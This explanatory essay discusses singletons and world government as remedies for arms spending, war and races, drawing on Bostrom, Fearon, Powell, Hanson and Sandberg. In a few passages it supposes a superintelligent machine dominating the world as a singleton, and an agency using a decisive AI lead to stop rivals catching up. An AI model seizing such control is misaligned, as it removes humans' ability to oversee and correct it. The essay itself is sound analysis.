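# Singletons and World Unification as Remedies for the Costs of Conflict

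## What is a singleton, and what counts as conflict waste?

World unification is the idea that all of humanity should live under a single highest authority. People have defended it on religious and moral grounds, and also on the economic ground that independent powers spend heavily to protect themselves from one another and a single order might save much of that expense. For example, two powers of equal size, alone in the world, might each have a yearly income of 100 and spend 10 of it on soldiers, missiles and border defences because they fear each other. That leaves them 180 of their joint income of 200 to live on. If both cut their forces by half, the balance between them would stay the same and they would have 10 more to share every year, but neither dares to go first. Whether they would do better under one authority that neither could defy depends on what it would cost to set up and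 run, how badly it might go wrong, and how much of the 20 they could save by treaty while staying independent.

Scholars of international relations call the situation of these two powers anarchy, meaning that no authority above states can reliably enforce their agreements. The term does not mean disorder, since states under anarchy trade, sign treaties and keep many of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) summarises the view of Hedley Bull and other theorists of "international society" that states without a common superior can still form a society with norms. But states have no one to turn to when a treaty partner cheats, so they rely on deterrence, which means discouraging attack by making sure that an attacker would lose more than it could gain. Deterrence can prevent every attack and still consume 10 out of every 100 for as long as the rivalry lasts.

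The proposed remedy is centuries old. Hobbes argued in *The Leviathan* (1651) that people with no common power over them live in a condition of war, and that they escape it by giving their power to one sovereign. He saw kings in the same condition towards each other, in the "posture of gladiators", with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. But he thought their subjects could work in safety behind those frontiers, and he saw no need for a sovereign over the kings. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed a permanent European federation whose members would jointly make war on any state that defied its congress. World government became a political movement after the atomic bombings of 1945. Albert Einstein called in 1946 for a world government with sole control of offensive weapons, and the United World Federalists, founded in 1947, wanted to turn the United Nations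 into a federation with power over armaments. Soviet leaders saw such plans as a means of American domination, and the Cold War ended any prospect of carrying them out. The idea still has defenders, including Koenig-Archibugi in *The controversial case for a world government*, and Sætra (2022) argues in *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government* that the case for a world government follows from Hobbes's own philosophy.

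### Bostrom's definition

A world government is only one way to give two rivals a common superior. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "singleton" to cover all the ways, borrowing it from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005), a short note that appeared in a journal in 2006 and grew out of remarks he published in 2002, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. This agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It can also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

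Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship, both familiar from the older debate. Others come from speculation about technology. A friendly superintelligent machine would qualify if it were so powerful that no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. So would what Bostrom calls a "transcending upload", a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced to superintelligence, if it came to dominate the world. Bostrom imagines that a superintelligent machine might only enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and that people would hardly notice it in their daily dealings.

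Bostrom's last two examples have no ruler. In one, every sufficiently advanced individual or culture comes to accept fundamentally the same values. He counts these values, together with everyone who holds them, as an "agency" in a broad sense. In the other, a single moral code spreads until it is universal. If the code tells its followers to favour one another, an outsider loses little while the followers are few. Once they are numerous and can reliably tell who complies, an outsider loses a good deal by not joining, even if he has no sympathy with the code, so everyone joins. If the code is also detailed enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society, the result is a singleton.

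The word "agency" fits these two cases only loosely. Contributors to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describe the requirement as humanity behaving "roughly like a coherent agent", which is probably the most that one can say. One drawback of this loose usage is that the question of who decides and how to remove them, which one can ask of a republic or a dictator, has no clear answer for a code. But the usage also allows for the possibility that rivals could disarm without anyone overseeing them.

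The concept is thus much wider than world government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four minimum features that Richard Falk, a writer on world order, gives for a world government: compulsory settlement of all disputes by a third party according to law, complete disarmament of states and regions, a global legislature with the means of enforcement, and some centralised leadership. A singleton could instead be a self-enforcing code, which has no legislature or leadership, or a machine that only prevents wars and might leave every national parliament as it was. Bostrom also warns against assuming that every singleton would have the faults of a large bureaucracy, such as rigidity and a tendency to expand its own powers. A singleton could also contain a great variety of people and groups with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

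Bostrom also doesn't count a world government as a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations lie within its reach. Suppose the two powers merge, and a settlement on Mars then declares independence and builds missiles. The merged government has to arm against Mars, and the old problem returns with a new pair of rivals. They would also have more to quarrel over, because the cosmic endowment, meaning all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could eventually reach and use, is vastly larger than the resources of one planet. Bostrom does allow that many singletons could exist in the universe if they were so far apart that none could ever affect another.

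In his account, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, including wars and arms races. He does not think this ability alone makes a singleton desirable, because a singleton may be good, bad or neutral. A bad one would ruin a whole civilisation instead of a single country, and it might be stable for ever.

### Who can overrule whom

Writers on world order use several related terms, which are easiest to tell apart by who has the final say when the centre and a member disagree.

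| Arrangement | Who can overrule whom | What the members keep |
|---|---|---|
| Hegemony | The strongest power can often press the others into line, but cannot count on overruling them | Their own armies and laws, and the option of allying against it |
| Federation | The centre overrules the members on an agreed list of subjects; on all others the members decide | Final authority over everything outside the list |
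| Unitary world state | The centre overrules every lower body on every subject | Whatever powers the centre delegates, until it takes them back |
| Singleton | Nobody can overrule or displace the highest agency, whatever its form | Anything from nothing to wide self-rule, depending on the singleton |

The world today has strong powers but no singleton. The United States spent $954 billion on its military in 2025 and China spent an estimated $336 billion, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026). Although the United States spends nearly three times as much, it cannot tax China or redraw its borders. The United Nations is not a singleton either, because it exists to help governments cooperate and has no general power to legislate for them. A world with several independent powers at the top is decentralised, even if they have signed many treaties.

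The first three rows of the table describe political or legal relations, while the last describes a fact about power. A federation or a unitary state may therefore also be a singleton, but need not be. A world federation whose members had given up their heavy weapons would probably be one. If some members kept nuclear arsenals and could leave at will, it would not be a singleton, regardless of its constitution. A unitary world state that could not put down a rebellion would not be one either.

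Alexander Wendt, a theorist of international relations who considers a world state inevitable, describes a borderline case of a singleton. His world state needs a procedure for making binding choices and the ability to command a collective response to threats, but it could let its members keep their national armies and control culture, the economy and local politics. It would have something like the first of Bostrom's powers, but on a strict reading it is doubtful that it would have the second, control over matters such as taxation. Bostrom does not say how many "major features" a singleton must control. It seems reasonable to count an authority as a singleton if it can reliably stop any member from making war on another or on the authority itself, and can raise the means to keep doing so.

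### Three kinds of conflict waste

Conflict waste is the resources lost to war, to arming and deterrence, and to races or investments that nobody would choose without a rival. It is a loss to the world as a whole. If one power seizes a province worth 50 from the other, the transfer itself leaves the world no poorer. The waste is the lives lost, the shells fired and the harvests missed because of the fighting.

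The most visible kind of conflict waste is destruction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the First World War killed almost ten million people and the Second more than fifty million. Both wars also ruined cities and industries. The average yearly loss is hard to estimate because great powers do not fight each other in most years, but a single bad decade can cause more destruction than the rest of a century. Any estimate of what unification would save therefore depends heavily on the assumed probability of a war worse than those of the past.

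Standing arms are a steadier loss and much easier to count. World military spending came to $2,887 billion in 2025, according to SIPRI, after eleven consecutive years of growth. That was $352 per person, or 2.5 per cent of world GDP, a share SIPRI calls the military burden. The two powers we began with each spend a tenth of their income on arms, four times the world average. That is extreme but realistic. Russia spent 7.5 per cent of its GDP on its military in 2025 and Ukraine spent 40 per cent, according to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *Global military spending rise continues*.

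The $2,887 billion does not measure what a single order would save. It combines the cost of standing arms with that of destruction, because Ukraine's share is the cost of fighting a war rather than deterring one. Some soldiers now keep order at home, and a world authority would still need people to do that work, as well as forces strong enough to hold its own position. If the two powers merged and then spent 2 out of every 100 on policing themselves, they would save 8 rather than 10. The total is also too small in one respect, because it leaves out what governments and firms do for security under other headings.

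Those other costs make up most of the last kind of waste, races and distorted investment. A country that could buy grain cheaply abroad grows it at home at twice the price, because a hostile neighbour might cut off the supply. A government builds a railway to a frontier for defence, though nobody wants to travel there. These costs may be large, but they do not appear in military budgets. Hobbes described the extreme form of this loss among individuals with no government, for whom there is "no place for industry, because the fruit thereof is uncertain". He did not think states suffered this loss, because they protect their subjects' work. He had a point, since the loss is surely far smaller between armed countries than between unprotected people, but it still exists, and it grows when rivals depend on each other for essential goods.

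Races also cause conflict waste. Bostrom writes that "arms races are costly even when they do not emanate in war", and in some races the prize is so large that each side has reason to move faster than it would otherwise think wise. Recent writers mostly have in mind the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Bostrom considers an agency that gains a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology and uses it to prevent everyone else from catching up. Two powers that both believe this possible will each try to get there first. The waste includes work duplicated in secret, safety tests that each side skips because it thinks it has no time for them, and any damage caused by the haste. It doesn't include the research itself, which both might have wanted at a slower pace.

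Not all competition produces conflict waste. When firms in two countries compete to build a better battery, their customers gain, and batteries might be worse without the competition. Failures of states to act together aren't always conflict waste either. If governments let a shared fishery collapse, they lose something valuable that a singleton might have saved, but the loss isn't conflict waste because no one armed or raced out of fear of a rival.

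## Why do independent powers spend on arms and wars that leave them all worse off?

The two powers in the opening example each spend 10 of their 100 on arms because the other does. Economists study this problem with contest models, in which rivals divide their resources between producing and arming, and arms decide who gets the output. In *Anarchy*, a survey of this work, Skaperdas (2005) credits Jack Hirshleifer as the first economist to argue that there is a basic trade-off between making things and taking what others have made. Most economic theory assumes that property is secure without any spending on protection. Skaperdas thinks this conflicts with the more basic assumption of self-interest, since someone who cared only about his own gain would use force whenever he gained by it.

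### Guns and butter

In the simplest version, each of several countries has resources R. It turns an amount G into guns and the rest into butter, which stands for everything people consume. The guns serve only to decide who gets the butter. All the butter goes into one pot, and each country's share depends on how its guns compare with everyone else's. The share can also represent the country's chance of winning the whole pot in a war, which is equivalent if the country cares only about its average gain.

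Each country's share of the pot is its guns, G, raised to the power m, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all countries. The exponent m measures how decisive arms are. If m is 1, a country with twice the guns of its only rival gets two thirds of the pot. If m is 0.1, it gets only 52 per cent. Skaperdas suggests a higher m for the Thirty Years War, with its large armies and artillery, than for the feudal levies of medieval Europe.

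Suppose there are n equal countries, each already spending G. If one of them turns another unit of butter into guns, the pot shrinks by one unit, and the country loses its own share of that unit, 1/n. In return its share of the pot rises by m(n − 1)/(n²G). The pot is n(R − G), so the gain is m(n − 1)(R − G)/(nG). The country goes on arming until this gain has fallen to 1/n, which happens when G = m(n − 1)(R − G). Rearranging gives the fraction of its resources that each country spends on arms:

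G/R = m(n − 1) / (1 + m(n − 1))

| Number of equal powers | m = 1 | m = 0.5 | m = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 33% | 9% |
| 3 | 67% | 50% | 17% |
| 5 | 80% | 67% | 29% |
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 47% |

With two powers and m = 1, each spends 50 of its 100 units on guns and ends up with 50 units of butter. If neither had armed, each would have had 100. Neither can disarm alone, because a country with no guns gets nothing when its rival has any. Ten powers end up much worse off than two, because each bears only a tenth of the butter lost when it arms, while nine tenths of the pot comes from the others.

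In the model, conflict also wastes output by making higher productivity a disadvantage. A country that is good at making butter gives up more of it for each gun, so it makes fewer guns. With m = 1, a country four times as productive as its rival ends up with half as many guns and a third of the pot. Skaperdas compares this to the nomads of Central Asia, who repeatedly conquered richer and more settled peoples, though he warns against taking the result literally, since productive countries are often powerful too. He also cites Gonzalez (2003), in which countries refuse a better technology even when it is free, because adopting it would put them at a disadvantage against their rivals. They lose the extra butter it would have produced.

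These numbers are far above the world military burden of 2.5 per cent of GDP that SIPRI reported for 2025. For two powers, the model would match that figure only if m were about 0.026. A country that doubled its guns would then raise its chance of victory from 50 per cent to 50.5 per cent, and it is hard to see why anyone would buy guns that made so little difference.

A more plausible reason for the gap is that the model assumes everything can be seized. In reality, distance and unwilling inhabitants would keep a conqueror from much of what a country produces. Suppose that only a twentieth of each country's output could be seized. Two powers with m = 1 would then spend exactly 2.5 per cent of their resources on arms, and ten powers would spend about 4.5 per cent. Nobody has measured the true share, and I chose a twentieth only to match actual spending, but the example shows how strongly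 arms spending depends on how much can be seized.

The model overstates the burden in two other ways. It treats every country as a rival of every other, though Portugal, for example, has no need to arm against Peru. It also has countries choose their guns only once, so they can't agree on lower levels and punish anyone who breaks the agreement. The table is therefore more useful for showing what raises arms spending than for forecasting it. Spending rises with more rivals and more decisive weapons, and it doesn't fall because countries want peace.

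### Why is there ever a war?

Even in this model, the countries have no reason to fight once they have armed. Two powers that have each spent 50 on guns have 100 units of butter between them. If a war would destroy a fifth of the butter, each can expect 40 from fighting, but each gets 50 if they divide it peacefully according to their strength. Skaperdas gives two further reasons to settle. War is a gamble, and most people dislike gambling with their lives and livelihoods. It can also leave each side with the wrong mix of resources, as when a conqueror gains land but the people who farmed it have fled. Settling still doesn't recover the 100 the rivals spent on guns.

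The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the same observation and asks why governments still go to war. Many scholars had accepted the answer of Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of anarchy, that "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it". Fearon thinks this explains only why war is possible. If fighting is costly whoever wins, the lack of a world authority to prevent it does not explain why two governments would fight rather than agree to a less costly settlement.

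In James Fearon's example, two states dispute something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and the war costs each side 20. War is therefore worth 50 − 20 = 30 to each state, and both prefer any division that gives each of them more than 30. These divisions make up the bargaining range, which is as wide as the two sides' costs added together, in this case 40. A change in relative strength shifts the range but does not eliminate it. If one state had a 70 per cent chance of winning, war would be worth 50 to it and 10 to its opponent, and both would still prefer any settlement that gave the stronger state between 50 and 90.

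In the last example, war is worth 50 to the stronger state, but a settlement at 60 would be better for both it and its opponent. The common explanation that one side expects to gain is therefore not enough to show why a war happens. This argument assumes that leaders don't prefer an even chance of everything or nothing to a certain half. Fearon thinks few leaders have been that fond of gambling, with Hitler as a possible exception.

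Fearon sets aside other explanations of war. Leaders may be irrational, or they may enjoy a war's benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. He considers the second explanation very important in practice. But neither depends on states being independent of one another, and he wants to know why even sensible governments that took all the losses into account might fight.

### Bluffing

A government knows things about its own army and determination that other governments don't. If both sides in the example were sure of victory, each would value war at 80 and refuse to accept less, and no division of 100 could satisfy them both. War can also happen when they agree on their relative strength. Suppose one state thinks there is a three-in-four chance that war would cost its opponent 20, and a one-in-four chance that it would cost only 5. It can demand 54, which the opponent will accept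 in either case, or 69, which the opponent will reject if war would cost it only 5. The larger demand carries a one-in-four risk of a war that is worth only 30 to the state making it, but a sensible government will still make that demand because it is worth about 59 on average.

Both sides would gain by exchanging what they know, so ignorance alone cannot be the cause. But each side has a reason to lie. If a state could get a better offer by claiming to be ready to fight, every state would claim it, and no one could rely on the claim. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders paid little attention. Their secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and a Russian government that meant to give way would have issued the same warning.

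A state may also have information that could prevent a war but is too valuable to reveal. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the Far East than Russia had about the Japanese army. If the Russians had known what the Japanese knew, they might have made the concessions Japan wanted over Korea and Manchuria. But they had no reason to believe Japan if it merely claimed it could win, and showing them how it planned to win would have reduced its chances.

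A government can make itself believed by doing something a bluffer would be unwilling to do, such as building weapons, mobilising troops, or committing itself so publicly that backing down would be humiliating. Private information therefore adds to conflict waste even when it doesn't lead to war, because states buy some arms to show that they are serious. Mobilisation is also dangerous, because both sides may commit themselves so far that neither can retreat. Fearon argues that a government may rationally accept some risk of war to be believed. It may even fight a war over something it values little, to show future opponents that it doesn't give in easily.

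### Promises that nobody can enforce

Even when neither side has any secrets, war can result from a commitment problem, in which a bargain would benefit both sides but fails because one cannot be trusted to keep it later. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. They could leave each other alone if there were a sheriff, but without one neither can believe the other's promise. The threat of later retaliation doesn't help, because whoever is shot may not survive to retaliate.

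For states, the equivalent is a large advantage from striking first. Suppose that in the earlier dispute over 100, with costs of 20 a side, whoever attacks first wins 75 per cent of the time. A surprise attack is then worth 55 to either side, so each needs at least 55 to leave the other alone, and 100 cannot be divided into two 55s. Some division is safe if the first attacker's chance of winning is below 70 per cent, but the range of safe divisions shrinks as the advantage grows. Fearon doubts that many wars have begun in quite this way. Even the European leaders of 1914, who had extreme views about the value of striking first, had all lived at peace with the same weapons until that summer. He thinks it more likely that first-strike advantages narrow the range of safe divisions and leave less room for the bluffing that goes on in any crisis.

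He considers preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one, to be more common. Suppose two states divide an income of 100 every year, and a war would settle the division for good but cost each of them the equivalent of 5 a year for ever. The rising state would win half the time if they fought today, but 90 per cent of the time from next year on. By attacking now, the declining state can expect 45 a year. If it waits, its rival can offer it at most the whole 100 this year, and will then be strong enough to demand 95 every year, leaving the declining state with 5. The rising state would promise to go on sharing equally, since 50 a year is better than the 45 it can expect from a war now. But the declining state knows that its rival will have no reason to keep the promise once it has grown stronger.

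The declining state in this story attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, not because it fears being attacked. Fearon describes the American war for Kuwait in 1991 in similar terms. Iraq was not going to invade the United States, but control of the Gulf's oil would have given Iraq great bargaining power. He also quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who thought every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

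Some disputes seem to leave no room for a bargain because nobody can divide the thing in dispute. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a quarrel over who should be king of Spain, and a throne can't easily be divided. Fearon accepts that this could cause a war but finds it unconvincing as an explanation, because states can compensate each other with money or with concessions elsewhere. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and President McKinley looked into buying Cuba in 1898 to avoid fighting for it. Sicilian mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out building contracts that they might otherwise have fought over. When governments can't make such deals, the obstacle is usually domestic politics.

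Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible prizes, such as a throne, are also commitment problems. Two states could always toss a coin for the throne, which would be less destructive than fighting, but the loser could still go to war, and nobody could enforce a promise not to. Powell finds a shared cause in preventive wars, surprise attacks, and disputes over things that would make their owner stronger in later disputes, such as a mountain pass. In all of them, power would shift quickly and by a large amount, and a state that is strong today can't rely on promises about what will happen once it is weaker.

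### Paying to keep the peace

These are all reasons for war, but great powers are at peace most years and still buy arms. Powell's *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (1993) models two states that can attack each other and that divide their resources between arms and consumption year after year. Peace lasts as long as each has enough arms to make attack unattractive to the other. Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) adds another use for arms. Its two states choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. They use arms to deter attack and take territory, as in Powell's model, but their arms also influence how they settle disputed issues without fighting.

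This example is much simpler than Fearon's model and its numbers are invented, but it follows the same logic. Each of the two powers from the start of the report gets 70 a year from its own territory. They also have disputes over matters such as fishing grounds, trade rules and influence over smaller neighbours. The stakes in these disputes are worth 60 a year in total, and the powers divide them in proportion to their arms. If they hold equal arms and don't fight, each gets 30 from the disputes, which gives it 100 a year minus whatever it spends on arms.

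If each power looked only at the current year, both would spend 15 on arms. If both were spending 10, either could gain about 1.4 from the disputes by spending 1 more. At 15 each, another unit would bring in only 0.97, so neither would add it. Each would be left with 85 and half of the stakes, the same share it would have had if both had spent far less on arms.

But they meet again every year, so they can do better. Suppose they agree to spend only 10 each, and each will go back to 15 for good if the other cheats. A cheat does best by spending about 14.5, which wins it a larger share of the disputes and leaves it about 1 better off that year. It then loses 5 in every later year, because both are back at 85 instead of 90, so it will keep the agreement unless it cares very little about the future. Each power saves 5 a year, and no higher authority has to enforce the agreement.

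The same threat cannot keep arms lower still, at 5 or at zero, because of what Fearon calls the war constraint, the lowest level of arms at which neither state would gain by suddenly mobilising and attacking. In the example, suppose that either power can add 10 units of arms before the other notices, at a negligible one-off cost, and that its chance of victory then equals its share of the two powers' total arms. A war destroys about a third of their combined income, so the winner has 135 a year from then on and no rival to arm against, while the loser has nothing.

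If both powers hold 5, an attacker goes to war with 15 against 5 and wins three times out of four. Attacking is worth about 101 a year to it on average, while peace is worth 95, so it attacks. If both hold 10, an attacker has 20 against 10 and wins two times out of three. War and peace are then both worth 90, so attacking brings no gain. An agreement to go below 10 would collapse, however sincerely both powers signed it and however much they cared about the future, because a power that expects to eliminate its rival has little reason to fear being punished for cheating.

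The minimum is as high as 10 partly because paying for arms makes peace less attractive. If arms were free, peace would be worth a full 100 to each power, and about 5.4 units apiece would be enough to deter an attack. But a power that pays for 5.4 units has only 94.6 left to enjoy in peacetime. It has less to lose from war, so its neighbour needs about 7.4 units to deter it. Buying those units makes peace worth less to the neighbour too, so the first power must also arm further. Once both have 7.4 units they need 8.5, then 9, and so on up to 10. This feedback accounts for nearly half of the final amount.

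Fearon describes the process as a "security externality", an effect of one state's spending on another state's safety. Even a purely defensive force has this effect, because paying for it makes its owner slightly less content with the status quo. But if both powers in the example spent more than 17.5, peace would break down again, because each would rather gamble on a war to end the expense.

This differs from the better-known "security dilemma", in which states arm because they can't be sure that others, like them, want only to keep what they have. Inspectors and frank conversation could in principle solve that problem, but in the example neither power is uncertain about anything. Each knows exactly how the other would behave if it let its own guard down. A state can also spend heavily on arms because of ambitions it doesn't share, since in Fearon's model one state tends to arm more when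 the other puts a higher value on territory.

He concludes that states can avoid some of the costs of anarchy without a government above them, but that others remain as long as the war constraint holds. In the example, repeated dealings save each power 5 of the 15 it would otherwise spend. The remaining 10 is the minimum, which depends on how easy it is to mount a surprise attack and how much a conqueror can expect to gain.

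Real states are far less unified and clear-headed than the two in this example, and its numbers are invented, so it can't be used to estimate how much of the actual 2.5 per cent treaties could remove. It does show what a common authority would have to do to remove the spending that treaties couldn't. A power that attacked a completely disarmed neighbour would have 135 a year instead of 100. If an authority could stop any attack, or take more than 35 a year from the attacker, both powers could safely disarm.

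## How much could a single order save?

In the last example, even the best safe agreement left each power spending 10 a year on arms, which only a higher authority could have saved. Advocates of unification generalise from cases like this one, and their argument needs four premises:

1. Rivalry between independent powers wastes resources.
2. The waste would persist instead of fading by itself as circumstances change.
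3. Only an authority above the rivals could end it.
4. Ending it in this way would not cost more than it saves.

Premises 1 and 2 determine how much there is to save. Someone can accept both and still oppose unification, so premises 3 and 4 need separate inquiry.

Premise 1 is true today, though the sum is smaller than many people expect. World military spending is 2.5 per cent of GDP. If a world authority kept a fifth of today's forces, as the merged powers did in the opening example, it would save about 2 per cent of world GDP, or $2.3 trillion a year. The fifth is a guess, and the figure leaves out the gains from prevented wars and from investments like the frontier railway. The world economy usually grows by more than that in a year, so on these figures unification would make people about as rich as they would otherwise have been a year later. The argument for a larger saving depends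 mostly on the future.

### Bostrom's four advantages

Bostrom lists four problems that a singleton could solve but many independent powers might not. One is arms races, a clear example of waste from conflict. He fears them most where future weapons, such as those based on nanotechnology, could cause human extinction.

Another form of conflict waste is a race to colonise space that would burn up much of the cosmic endowment, even if the colonists never fought each other.

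Bostrom also wants to prevent a single state, group or person from gaining a decisive technological advantage and using it to harm everyone else or take enormous resources. Most of this loss isn't waste, because the resources change hands without disappearing. Taking them need not involve war either. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a country that uses a temporary lead to claim unowned resources in the solar system. The sun gives out about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so the country could outgrow all the others. The waste from conflict would come from countries racing to gain that lead. Bostrom accepts that the winner might itself form a singleton. His argument therefore supports creating a singleton beforehand that divides the benefits more fairly, rather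 than welcoming any singleton.

His remaining worry is evolutionary competition, which favours whatever survives and spreads, whether or not anyone values it. A singleton could deliberately change which traits help a group to survive and multiply. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives the rise of agriculture as a historical example. Farming fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farmers tended to win fights over territory, and nearly everyone ended up a farmer. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. In Bostrom's most extreme example, digital minds might lose conscious experience altogether if it gave them no economic advantage.

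Evolutionary competition can involve conflict, as the fights over farmland show, but it doesn't require it. Firms or digital minds that never threatened one another could still change in ways that nobody wanted. Assadi claims only that almost no one would have chosen the result, not that it must be bad. A peace treaty could not recover this loss, so it would be a mistake to add it to the losses from war and arms.

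### Hanson's race for the stars

Bostrom's argument about the colonisation race relies on a model by the economist Robin Hanson. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) tried to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens, and asked how colonists would behave after spreading through space for a very long time with nobody controlling them.

Hanson's colonists live at "oases", such as stars, with almost empty space between them. A colony grows by using up local resources, then puts what it has into "seeds", spacecraft that can each found another colony. Faster and tougher seeds take more resources to build, and some seeds are lost on the way. Hanson assumes that whoever first reaches an unclaimed oasis keeps it, because he doubts that anyone could enforce a prior claim against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. He ignores differences in the resources needed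 for defence. Every colony has the same technology, which has stopped improving. Colonists differ in what they want, each colony makes its own decisions, and colonization has gone on long enough for those differences to matter.

Suppose some colonies spend part of their resources on cities and gardens, while others spend everything on launching seeds. The second group can send more seeds, or faster ones, so it reaches the next stars first. Its descendants do the same and are first to reach the stars after that. Eventually the frontier contains only colonists who travel at the highest average speed they can sustain, even if most people at the start wanted gardens.

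Hanson shows how much this competition would consume. Let N be the number of seeds a colony launches and A the number it must launch for one to survive on average, so that each colony founds N/A new ones. If N is 1,000 and A is 500, each colony founds two. But a colony could leave sooner, with only 500 seeds, and still replace itself, and its descendants would gradually pull ahead. Leaving sooner has this advantage as long as N is larger than A, so at a stable frontier the two must be equal. Each colony then grows enormously at its star, but on average only one of its seeds survives to found another, so all of that growth is lost in the space between stars.

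Colonies would also put far more resources into each seed to lose fewer of them. Suppose the risk of destruction is the same in every light-year of the journey, and a colony must launch a trillion seeds for one to arrive. If a tougher design halves the risk per light-year, the colony needs to launch only a million. It would therefore use up to a million times as many resources to make each tougher seed.

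In Hanson's model, colonists who fall behind the frontier inherit their ancestors' priorities and hurry to catch up instead of settling down. He compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Resources that take too long to exploit, perhaps including most starlight and most of the mass of stars, would survive the first wave, which limits the loss. Slower colonists might use them later. A second wave moving at 79 per cent of the speed of the first would reach about half its volume, since volume grows with the cube of distance. Hanson says neglecting such slower waves is perhaps the most serious omission in his analysis.

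In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), a later and less technical account of the model, Hanson explains that colonists could expand as slowly as they liked if a government kept them all to nearly the same priorities. But that government would have to exist before the race began. While the economy near Earth is still growing quickly, richer and better-equipped expeditions could overtake anyone who broke the rules. Once that growth slows, the fastest colonists are beyond the reach of threats or rewards from home. Hanson does not forecast that the race will consume everything. He claims only a chance of at least 5 per cent that his assumptions apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants, which, taken literally, implies an expected share of at least 0.25 per cent.

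### Would a race really burn so much?

The main objection is that colonists may make too few stops for selection to remove everyone who cares about something other than speed, which would take many generations. Hanson's colonists hop between oases, and his 2008 chapter assumes that no seed can reliably cross a million light-years in one rapid voyage. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, cites earlier work with Stuart Armstrong suggesting that a civilisation could use a small part of one solar system to send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. Those probes would copy themselves only a few times, so competition would have little opportunity to change what they did on arrival.

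Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, also calculates how much matter it would take to send probes at high speed. Unlike Hanson, he assumes that engineers can turn matter into energy with perfect efficiency. Probes could then travel at 87 per cent of the speed of light using no more than the resources of the solar system. Raising each probe's energy to the limit at which it would start to create particles out of the background radiation of space would take about a hundred million times as much matter. The reachable universe contains something like 10²² stars, so a hundred million solar systems would be only one in a hundred trillion of them.

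Sandberg does find a situation in which rivals could use up any amount of resources. If both can already launch probes at the highest speed that dust and radiation allow, neither can win by going faster. Each can still improve its chances by launching more probes, like someone buying extra lottery tickets. Whether this would use up a significant share of the stars depends on how many extra probes were worth launching, which Sandberg doesn't estimate.

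Colonists who care about more than speed might also keep up by postponing their other goals. They could race as hard as everyone else and instruct their probes to pursue those goals once no unclaimed stars remained within reach. If the instructions slowed the probes by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years. In an endless universe even that lag would eventually decide the outcome, but the expansion of space puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race has an end. The plan requires instructions that never drift and descendants who follow them, and Hanson lists drift in colonists' preferences among the factors he has not modelled.

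Wei Dai, a computer engineer, raised another objection on a mailing list in March 1998, while Hanson was still revising the paper. He suggested that if regions compete with their neighbours, the pressure for speed should apply only at their borders, and the interiors might remain relatively untouched. Hanson (1998), in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, doubted that the interiors would stay that way for long but said that one would need a model to tell.

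Hanson's mechanism is sound if his assumptions hold, but the size of the loss depends on how far a probe can travel without stopping, which nobody knows. Sandberg's calculation seems the better guide to expansion between galaxies. It is less reassuring about a slow advance from star to star, where colonists would go through many more generations.

### Does the waste persist?

The contest model from the previous section gives one reason to expect that it would. In that model, the share of resources that powers spend on arms doesn't depend on how rich they are, so growth alone doesn't reduce it. But the share does fall when an attacker could seize a smaller fraction of output, and with m = 1 it can't exceed that fraction, however many rivals there are. If an attacker could seize only a thousandth of their output, two powers would each spend 0.05 per cent of their resources on arms.

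The seizable fraction of resources might become very small between the stars. Sandberg expects that a civilisation able to turn matter into energy could destroy its resources rather than let an invader have them, so an invader who wanted only the resources would lose by attacking. Hanson (2008) likewise assumes that even a moderately developed colony could defend itself with far fewer resources than an invasion would take, though he allows that long-range weapons might still destroy it. Both are assumptions about technology that nobody has built. If they are right, two neighbouring star systems might need hardly any arms, and Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that the first owners could then hold their stars indefinitely.

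Easy defence would not prevent the race for unclaimed stars, however, because it protects only what someone already holds. It would probably make the race fiercer, since whoever reached a star first would keep it for good. Rivalry would then consume many resources while powers shared one planet and raced for stars, but very few afterwards. Premise 2 would therefore be false for nearly all the time after the race.

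Assadi argues that a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong defensive advantage could end competitive pressure, and that it is difficult to see what else could. Anyone confident that competition will not shape the future must therefore be confident that at least one of the three will come about.

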